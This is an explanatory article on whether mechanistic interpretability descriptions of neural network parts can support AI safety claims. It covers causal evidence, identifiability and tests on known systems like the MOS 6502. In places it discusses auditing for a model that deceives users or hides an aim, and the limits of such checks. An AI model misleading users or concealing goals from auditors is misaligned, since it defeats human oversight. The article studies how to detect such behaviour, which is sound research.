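# Structural and causal descriptions of neural network components as evidence for AI safety claims

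## Parts, wiring and claims about behaviour

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal parts of a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Researchers list those parts, label them by what they respond to and trace how they connect. The result is a structural description if they obtain it without changing the network. Developers and auditors would like to base safety claims on such descriptions, for instance that a certain part makes a language model refuse dangerous requests, or that a model has no hidden aim. Whether they can depends on what the description contains and how much the claim asserts.

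### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes from a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. A neuron, the smallest unit of the calculation, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero.

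Most large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds further vectors to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only through it. A component "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

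Two kinds of component, attention heads and feedforward blocks, write to the stream. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens' streams to the current token's stream. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves. A feedforward block contains the neurons and works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and the model turns those scores into probabilities.

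Since the components only ever add to the stream, the scores split into a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it in this form, where W_U is the unembedding matrix and x is the token's initial vector (the formula leaves aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation):

logits = Σ (head outputs) · W_U + Σ (feedforward outputs) · W_U + x · W_U

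The middle term is absent in the attention-only models of *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025). Each remaining term is one component's direct contribution to the answer. But a head's output also feeds into every later layer and changes what those layers add. So although the sum is exact, it does not show how the answer would change if the head were missing.

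### Features and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several kinds of input, which makes them hard to label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence for this in both neurons and attention heads. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that each concept is rarely active. Many neurons do have to share the residual stream's dimensions. A feedforward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by the middle of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one.

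Researchers look for features, which are directions in a network's activations, each of which they take to represent one concept. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the literature uses "feature" both for the direction and for the property of the input that it represents, such as positive sentiment. Researchers can find a direction without knowing which property it represents.

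The most popular tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction for each position in that list and rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

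Here the z's are the numbers in the list and the d's are the directions. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few non-zero z's. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given z is largest and write a label for its direction, often with a language model's help. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that this procedure yields a set of directions that rebuilds the activations sparsely, but does not establish that the set is unique.

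### Inventory, wiring diagram and circuit map

Once researchers have identified a network's parts, they can produce three kinds of structural description. A component inventory is a list of neurons, heads or features, each labelled with what it responds to. A wiring diagram is a graph of which parts feed into which, sometimes with connection strengths. A circuit map shows the subset of parts and connections that its makers say carries out a particular task. The glossary of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) similarly defines a circuit as the path through a model's components that computes some behaviour.

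A circuit map includes causal claims as well as structural description. Leaving a part off the map implies that the task does not need it, which is a causal claim about how the output would change if the part changed. Researchers therefore seldom draw circuits from structure alone. Ferrando and colleagues list the usual techniques as attention patterns, direct contributions to the logits and activation patching, which is an intervention. A published circuit map often mixes description and experiment, and readers have to separate the two to know what it supports.

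Researchers also have some freedom in choosing the parts. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no one true decomposition of a network because, like an organism, it has mechanisms at several levels. In their view, the useful level depends on whether someone wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a part's contribution. The experimenter sets the part's activation to zero, to its average over other inputs or to its value on one other input, and lets the rest of the calculation run. If the output barely changes, the model did not need that part's normal activation for that input, given that replacement. A part may never be at zero in ordinary use, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeroing it can push the model outside its natural range of activations. The experimenter may then be measuring the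 disturbance rather than the part's role.

Activation patching needs two prompts, for example "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The experimenter runs both, copies one part's activation from the Italy run into the France run and checks whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. In causal inference notation, the patched output is f(x | do(c = h̃)), the model's output on prompt x when the experimenter sets part c to the value h̃. Patching detects only what differs between the prompts so, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, it would miss the parts that carry information common to both, such as that the answer is a city. A weak effect is also hard to interpret, because later components sometimes compensate for a change upstream, which researchers call self-repair.

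### A unit with two inputs

Even a very small network can show that structure alone does not determine behaviour. One example is a single unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and a weight of 1 on both connections. The unit outputs 1 if the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed this kind of unit in 1943 as a simplified model of a nerve cell, and Khapra's *McCulloch Pitts Neuron* gives the same rule.

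| Inputs | Sum | Output with threshold 0.5 | Output with threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes OR with a threshold of 0.5 and AND with a threshold of 1.5. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases, even if it includes the connection strengths.

Suppose the unit controls refusals, with one input signalling a mention of poison and the other a request for instructions. The OR version refuses a parent who asks which garden plants are poisonous. The AND version answers the parent and refuses only requests for instructions involving poison. Nobody could tell from the wiring which version they had.

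Observing the unit's activity may not distinguish the two versions either. If the two signals always occur together in the available data, both versions give identical outputs, and a label such as "responds to requests for poisoning instructions" fits both. An ablation does distinguish them, because when both inputs are on, setting one to zero leaves the OR unit at 1 but drops the AND unit to 0. This result also needs careful interpretation, since the OR unit depends on its inputs even though removing either one alone changes nothing here. It turns off only when both are removed.

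### Complete data and incomplete summaries

The missing item in this example is the threshold. It is one of the unit's parameters (in practice, engineers store it with the weights), so anyone who has all the parameters can fill in the table. In a large language model, the complete weights and the architecture likewise determine the next-token probabilities after every possible prompt. They also determine the result of every ablation and patch, because a researcher can overwrite an activation and compute the rest. People's summaries of the weights leave out some of the information needed to predict these results.

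Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, ask why nobody feels that they grasp how a network tells a cat from a dog, even though researchers have all its weights and elementary operations and can run any experiment they like. They answer in terms of compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Go has no known set of rules like this, and any short list omits much that would improve play. They suspect that networks trained on complicated tasks resemble Go, since most of what such a network stores comes from a complicated world. In their account, image classifiers of the time did not readily compress below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the compressed versions were not human-readable.

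Others were more hopeful. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) says that a satisfying description may not exist for every trained network, but that it is reasonable to expect some description shorter than a list of all weights and activity values. An earlier paper, *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), asks what minimal set of measurements is needed for understanding.

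Safety work can proceed without an answer, because few safety claims need a short description of the whole model. They need a summary that keeps whatever the claim depends on. An inventory omits the effects of its parts on the output, and adding entries will not supply them. A wiring diagram can omit thresholds, as the two-input unit shows, and a circuit map omits the rest of the model. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat every description of a component's role as a hypothesis until it has passed a test, and they complain that the field has often confused hypotheses with conclusions.

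### Five sorts of claim

The claims that people make from structural descriptions differ greatly in strength. It helps to sort them by what would prove them wrong.

| Claim | Safety example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | This feature responds to deceptive text | Deceptive passages leave it inactive, or honest ones activate it just as much |
| Contribution | Changing this feature alters refusals on the tested prompts | Refusals on those prompts stay the same after the change |
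| Mechanism | This circuit is how the model refuses | The model refuses as before without the circuit, or by a different process within it |
| Prediction under new conditions | The circuit will also produce refusals against jailbreaks that nobody has tried | A new jailbreak gets past it |
| Absence | Nothing else in the model produces refusals | One other route to a refusal |

Joshi and colleagues, who sort evidence by Pearl's ladder of causal questions, use refusal to show how easily one claim can be mistaken for another. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If they overwrite the activations and the refusal rate changes, they can claim that the activations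 contribute to refusal under the conditions tested. They still cannot call the layer *the* refusal mechanism or expect the result to hold for novel jailbreaks.

Presence claims about deception have a further weakness, because a feature that responds to deceptive text might respond to stories about liars and remain inactive when the model itself misleads a user. Williams and colleagues list detecting deception from model internals as an open problem in the field, partly because it is unclear whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires.

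A mechanism claim requires evidence that a circuit's parts produce the behaviour in the way described, not just that the circuit matters. The evidence also has to rule out rival accounts, which is the question of identifiability. One common measure is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the experimenter ablates everything outside it. A high score is good evidence that the circuit suffices on the prompts used, but weaker evidence that no other circuit would. Joshi and colleagues describe the usual result of circuit discovery as an effect of the chosen ablation, "not yet a unique localisation".

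Developers usually want to predict a model's behaviour under new conditions, because users will write prompts that no tester thought of. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding to include successful prediction of behaviour even on arbitrary inputs. A circuit can pass every test on one set of prompts and prove brittle on another. The ordered claims do not strictly imply one another, though, since somebody might predict a model's refusals quite well from a statistical regularity without knowing the mechanism.

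Claims of absence, such as "the model has no hidden aim", are the hardest to establish, and safety arguments often rely on them. A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found the thing had it been there. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat-formatted text had them. An auditor using only the first set could have concluded that the model had no representation of refusal. The two-input unit has only four possible inputs, so checking them all establishes what it never does. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so nobody can establish absence by trying them all.

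## Theory of what each kind of evidence can establish

A researcher can observe a network as it runs, change something inside it, or ask how a particular run would have gone if something inside had been different. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls these association, intervention and counterfactual, and arranges them as rungs of a ladder. Evidence from a lower rung does not settle a question on a higher one. Evidence from the same rung as the question can also fall short, because several incompatible explanations may pass the same test.

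### Three rungs, applied to refusal

Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to a model that refuses some prompts (y = 1) and complies with others (y = 0). They write x for the prompt and h for the representation at a chosen layer, meaning the layer's activations or a re-expression of them.

On the first rung, researchers only record h and y. They might train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse. If the activations are informative, then

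p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

so the probability of refusal given the activations differs from the overall probability. This shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, not that the model uses the information. Joshi and colleagues cite two results that show how wide the gap can be. John Hewitt and Percy Liang found that probes could fit even random labels, and Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that the accuracy of a probe for some property did not correlate with the property's importance to the model's task.

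On the second rung, researchers overwrite h with a chosen value h̃, let the rest of the calculation run and compare

p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y)

Conditioning on h, as on the first rung, selects the runs in which h happened to take some value, and whatever caused that value is still present in those runs. Setting h directly stops those causes from affecting it, so an upstream concept that drives both h and refusal can no longer explain the result. If the refusal rate changes, the layer contributes to refusal under the tested conditions, though other routes may have the same effect.

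The third rung concerns a single case. Suppose a jailbreak has worked, so that on prompt x₀ the model had activations h₀ and complied with a harmful request. The question is which value h̃ would have made

y_{h←h̃}(x₀) = 1

that is, would have made the model refuse this very prompt. An answer supports a claim about that run and no other. Pearl's procedure for reaching one has three steps. Abduction infers from the observed run whatever unrecorded factors shaped it, action sets the variable to its new value, and prediction works out the result with those factors held fixed. Take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To ask what it would have answered if layer 5 had held its activations from a sentence about the Colosseum, a researcher would infer the background factors of the Paris run, swap in the Colosseum activations and recompute. Joshi and colleagues argue that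 ordinary activation patching performs only the middle step, and that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are therefore second-rung claims in stronger language.

Their argument is more persuasive for counterfactuals about concepts than for those about raw activations. In a network with fixed weights and no random sampling, the prompt determines every activation, so there is nothing about the activation values left to infer by abduction. Running the Eiffel Tower prompt again with the Colosseum activations therefore shows what the model would have output with those activations. It is harder to answer a question about a concept, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because researchers need to know which activations represent that recognition and what else ought to change with it. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open problem to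 determine when patching in transformers coincides with a true counterfactual.

### Identifiability

Joshi and colleagues take three more terms from causal inference. An estimand is the quantity whose exact value would answer the question. For a probe, it is how well the activations predict refusal, and for a patching experiment, it is the average change in the refusal rate. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available observations and experiments cannot distinguish. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and different values for different classes. Measuring it then shows which class is right, but not which hypothesis within that class.

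If the inputs to the two-input unit described earlier are always both off or both on, every threshold above 0 and up to 2 fits the data. Ablating one of two active inputs distinguishes thresholds up to 1, which make the unit an OR, from thresholds above 1, which make it an AND. This is enough if only the logical function matters, but it doesn't identify the exact threshold, since thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 behave identically on inputs of 0 and 1.

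More data of the same kind would not have helped, and the same is true of sparse autoencoders. Let r be the encoder and q the decoder, and let a be any reversible remixing of the numbers in between. Then

q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

so an autoencoder with encoder a⁻¹∘r and decoder q∘a rebuilds every activation exactly as well as the original. One version might have separate features for speech and music, and the other might blend them. The training penalty for non-zero numbers excludes many remixes, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. A label on one of the features then describes the solution that training happened to reach.

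### Causal abstraction, step by step

Claims about mechanism are often claims that a network implements a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a formal account of what that means. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined it for causal models in general, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and reuses one of Geiger's test problems. The network receives four short vectors, x₁ to x₄, and must output whether "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are either both true or both false.

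The procedure starts with a candidate algorithm, written as a graph of variables. Here the algorithm might compute v₁ (whether x₁ equals x₂) and v₂ (whether x₃ equals x₄), then output whether v₁ and v₂ are equal. Another candidate might compute only v₁ separately and do the rest in a single step. Both give the right answer on every input, so we cannot tell them apart from behaviour alone.

Researchers next map the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so they use a reversible function φ, called the alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates. They assign some coordinates to v₁ and others to v₂, and leave the rest unused.

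The test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that uses a base input and a source input. Suppose both pairs match in the base, so v₁ and v₂ are true and the correct output is "yes". In the source, x₁ and x₂ differ. In the algorithm, replacing the base's v₁ with the source's v₁ makes v₁ false and leaves v₂ true, so the output changes to "no". In the network, the researcher runs both inputs, copies the coordinates assigned to v₁ from the source run into the base run, converts back with φ⁻¹ and runs the later layers. The network passes if it also outputs "no".

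Repeating this over N combinations of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (number of swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / N

A score of 1 means the network responded to every swap as the algorithm would. Trying every map is impractical, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search. This method trains φ by gradient descent to make the two outputs agree, then measures accuracy on new inputs. Their φ is linear, so it can rotate the activation space but not bend it.

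A high score is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the researcher has changed the network and predicted the effect. Joshi and colleagues still class it as second-rung evidence, since it describes a pattern across pairs of inputs. The swaps also use only values that the network reaches on actual inputs. Training has fitted φ to produce the agreement that the score measures, which becomes important once φ is allowed to be complicated.

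### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests of this kind rule out all but one explanation. They chose networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to specify both an algorithm made of logic gates and where in the network its steps take place. Many such algorithms compute XOR. One computes the OR and the AND of the inputs and returns 1 when OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

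They searched in two directions, matching the field's two main strategies. Starting from circuits, they ran every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Starting from algorithms, they tried only two candidates and looked for groups of neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

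These totals count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, so they overstate the disagreement about what the network computes. Some of the disagreement is real, though, because two different algorithms passed an interventional test without error. A perfect circuit is also weaker evidence than it appears, because when 85 subnetworks can each produce the behaviour alone, finding one of them does not show that damaging it would stop the behaviour.

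The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. The circuit figures are lower bounds because they had to skip the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but they saw no significant change beyond about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks are less ambiguous, although nobody can extrapolate from six logic gates to a language model.

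Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They concede that these networks are far from a transformer trained on internet text, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Researchers have also found competing circuits in language models through intervention experiments.

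### Maps that can fit almost anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such limit the notion is empty, because under five assumptions any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network. These are that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are; that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer; that for every output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it; that the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps; and that the network solves the task.

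The proof roughly works by showing that if no layer loses information about the input, a complicated enough φ can recover the input, compute v₁ and place the answer in the assigned coordinates. φ⁻¹ can then produce activations from which the remaining layers compute the required output. The map then performs the computation that researchers wanted to find in the network. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

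They therefore tried to learn some, including on networks that violate the last assumption. The task was indirect object identification, a standard exercise in the field. After "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Ana". Their candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other name. If a researcher replaces the variable's value with its value from a sentence in which the first person gives, the algorithm's answer to the example changes to "Ben". A network that implements the algorithm should change its answer too.

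Sutter and colleagues ran this test on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of openly released language models with copies saved throughout training. Their non-linear maps were small reversible neural networks. Only the 160- and 410-million-parameter models ever learned the task, yet the maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. At every size, the maps also reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. These models had learned nothing about names or giving, so the perfect score reflected the power of the maps and the fact that random activations still preserve the input.

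The 410-million-parameter model starts to succeed at the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every point in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked its ability at the task. On the vector-matching problem, the intermediate variables seemed easier to find in early layers than in the third when linear maps were used, but this pattern disappeared with non-linear maps.

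The exception was a third candidate algorithm, which first copies x₁ and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too small. The result does show that the maps people can train today do not fit every algorithm, even if the theorem implies that some map would.

### Restricting the map

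Allowing only simple maps can help, as in the Pythia results, where linear maps separated a trained model from an untrained one. But restricting the test to linear maps assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts in linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If an auditor used linear maps to look for a variable such as "the user is being deceived" and got a low score, they could not tell whether the variable was missing or encoded in another way. Restricting the maps therefore reduces false alarms but makes the auditor more likely to miss a variable that is present, which weakens claims of absence.

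Nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow, which is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper. Researchers never resolved the same dispute about probes, where a powerful classifier can memorise what a weak one cannot find. They did develop controls, such as checking how well the probe fits random labels, and Arora and colleagues have applied that control to causal abstraction. Scores on an untrained copy of the network would give another baseline, because a high score there cannot reflect anything the network learned.

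The ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found also remains when the maps are simple. They assigned logic gates directly to groups of neurons, with no trained map, and still found 159 perfect placements. Preferring the smallest circuit did not leave a single candidate in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node justifies discarding a different explanation. They suggest stricter criteria that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to include a causal justification for whatever it leaves out.

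### Claiming an equivalence class

Another reply is to stop seeking a unique explanation and claim only what all the surviving explanations share. Méloux and colleagues mention a more relaxed version, which judges explanations by their usefulness. Joshi and colleagues instead ask how narrow the class of surviving explanations must be for a given purpose. Sorting prompts into two groups requires the least narrowing, because any reversible linear transformation of the representation (plus a shift) preserves a linear boundary between the groups. Steering a model requires identifying the correct subspace for the concept, and editing a single stored fact requires identifying the individual elements.

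Some methods come with a proof of which class they recover. Joshi and colleagues developed sparse shift autoencoders, which train on pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences vary enough, the method recovers the concepts up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, it cannot separate them. The guarantee covers only the representation, so researchers still need interventions to find out whether the model uses it in its computation.

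In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to identify that algorithm. They generate variants of each model by altering parts that seem irrelevant to the task, then compare the variants' internal representations. The score is near 1 if a variant of the first model resembles the second model about as often as it resembles the model it was made from, and near 0 if the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart.

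The score was calibrated on a task with known answers, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The test set contained 100 variants of each of six hand-coded transformers, four that sort the list and two that count. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. The score was also applied to indirect object identification, where earlier researchers had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, although two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 more than expected.

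A test like this could let researchers study a small model and apply the result to a large one, but it shares a weakness with the methods it is meant to improve. Sun and Toneva made variants of a language model by altering the components outside a published circuit, so they relied on that circuit to decide which components were irrelevant. If several circuits pass, choosing a different one might produce other variants and perhaps another score.

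### What a mechanistic explanation has to be

Both replies assume that a network contains something for an explanation to be right about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend that assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that generalises has picked up regularities from its training data and has internal structure that reflects them. In their view, the steps the network takes from input to output are already an explanation of its answer. They call this the ur-explanation, and researchers try to extract it.

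Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the network's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's intermediate activations layer by layer. The usual faithfulness score for circuits measures behavioural faithfulness. A circuit could reproduce all of a model's refusals and still misrepresent how the model produces them.

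They define mechanistic interpretability by four properties of the explanations it seeks:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network itself, and not the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling around it.
- Ontic: it refers to things that exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output. A correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose would not qualify.
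- Falsifiable: evidence could show it to be wrong.

They also adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and patching in activations from another input must be able to make the model misrepresent the property. A probe can establish the first condition, but the other two need interventions, so claiming that activations represent a property requires second-rung evidence.

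Work by Méloux and by Sutter challenges this view. Comparing an explanation's steps with a network's activations requires a map between them. If any map is allowed, nearly every explanation can be made to match whatever an experiment shows, which makes it hardly falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the first three properties at length but say little about the fourth. They also assume that the ur-explanation is unique, but the footnote that promises an argument for this has a broken cross-reference. Their case makes it reasonable to look for a fact of the matter about how a network works, but it doesn't provide a test for identifying that fact.

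They also acknowledge that how precise an explanation should be depends on its use, and that a safety guarantee needs more precision than a rough attempt at steering. An explanation of one model may not account for a system that combines several models or calls on outside tools. The whole project also relies on the conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, and they offer no argument for it.

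### Whether papers state their assumptions

When evidence supports a mechanism only under certain assumptions, readers need to know them. Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the rung of each method with the rung that the claim's wording implied. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method's, for example when a paper used "encodes" for something that a probe can decode. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" do not count as claims of uniqueness. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, annotated the claims. Other language models repeated the annotations with moderate agreement, and people checked only some of them. Joshi and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a sign of unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

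Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They chose ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, and a single coder judged each on four questions: (1) whether the abstract makes a causal claim, and on what basis; (2) whether the main text states the assumptions under which the claim follows; (3) whether the paper tests if those assumptions could be false; and (4) whether it offers a validation metric, such as faithfulness or an ablation effect, instead of stating the assumptions.

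None of the ten papers had a section on its identifying assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Two papers made explicit causal claims in the abstract without stating the basis for them, and the other eight made implicit causal claims. None fully tested an assumption, though three included a partial check. Five treated a validation metric as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part. The two that did distinguish them both studied how the metrics fail.

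A description can pass a test without identifying the mechanism, which Lin and Liu summarise as "validation is not identification". In activation patching, a measured effect shows that the patch changed the output. Concluding that the patch revealed a mechanism also requires evidence that it did not work through a normally dormant pathway, which the size of the effect cannot provide. In causal abstraction, a high interchange score could come from a spurious alignment that the optimiser found, as it did in the untrained Pythia models.

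Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers. Again, neither coder found a section dedicated to assumptions in any paper. Between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a metric for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. All six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction made this substitution, but only two of the seven on activation patching did, and researchers had already published warnings about misleading results from that method.

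The larger sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and abstracts rarely mention a section on assumptions. The finding that such sections are missing therefore rests mainly on the ten hand-picked papers whose main text Lin and Liu examined. They acknowledge that neither sample can show how common the problem is. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take this as support for their case, because clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to code, but an unclear coding scheme would also produce low agreement.

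The remedy they propose comes from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to say what would have to be true for their data to reveal it. A paper on mechanistic interpretability would:

1. state in the abstract whether its claim is causal or associational;
2. name the strategy that identifies any causal claim;
3. list its assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each;
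4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what would be left of the conclusions if the key assumptions were false.

Lin and Liu's norm would exempt papers that avoid causal language. They apply it to the 2023 paper that first described a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2. Under the norm, that paper would have listed three assumptions and tested the first two: that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate parallel pathways, and that the difference between the scores for the two names captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu accept that authors could reduce a section on assumptions to boilerplate, and ask reviewers to check that the assumptions have substance.

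## Tests on systems whose workings or wiring are already known

The assumptions behind a structural description are easiest to check when researchers already know the right answer by other means. Engineers know how a microprocessor works because they designed it. Biologists have mapped the wiring of a worm's nervous system and of parts of a fly's brain, and can compare predictions from the map with recorded activity. Researchers can also train a transformer to carry out a chosen algorithm and see whether their methods find it.

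### The MOS 6502 microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip from its overall logic down to single transistors. An earlier team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation tracks the voltage on every wire and can run early video games.

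The complete wiring and the known switching rule of a transistor were therefore enough to predict what the chip would do, but they did not explain how it works. Engineers describe the chip as a set of registers, an instruction decoder and an arithmetic unit, with adders inside the arithmetic unit and logic gates inside the adders. No available algorithm recovered this hierarchy from the connections. A clustering method sorted the transistors in one region into several "types", but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

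Jonas and Kording then damaged the simulated chip by forcing one transistor at a time into its "on" state. After each change, they started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall and checked whether each game drew its first frame.

| Effect of the damage | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

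(The published counts add up to 3,511, which is one too many.)

Disabling some of the 186 transistors stopped only Donkey Kong. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, which any program can use, so it would be a mistake to call them Donkey Kong transistors. The program in memory determines which game runs. Donkey Kong happened to need these transistors while starting up and the other two games did not, but a fourth game might well need them too.

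The experiment supports the claim that these transistors contribute to starting Donkey Kong, but only for this form of damage. It does not show what they compute or what they would do in other games. The 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect are also hard to interpret, because the experiment checked only whether the games started. Forcing transistors off instead of on might also have given different counts.

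The study therefore counts against naive lesion experiments as much as against wiring diagrams. Recording activity was no better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five examples that Jonas and Kording display have no direct role in setting it. Researchers can make the same mistakes with language models. If ablating a component stops refusals, the component might detect harmful requests, or it might perform some general function that refusing those prompts requires.

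Jonas and Kording think that better experiments would have helped. If they had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, for example, damaging it would have revealed more about the parts that perform that operation. They also warn against generalising from processors to brains. But a designed chip should, if anything, be easier to analyse than a brain, since it is deterministic and has a clear modular layout.

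### The worm's wiring and its signals

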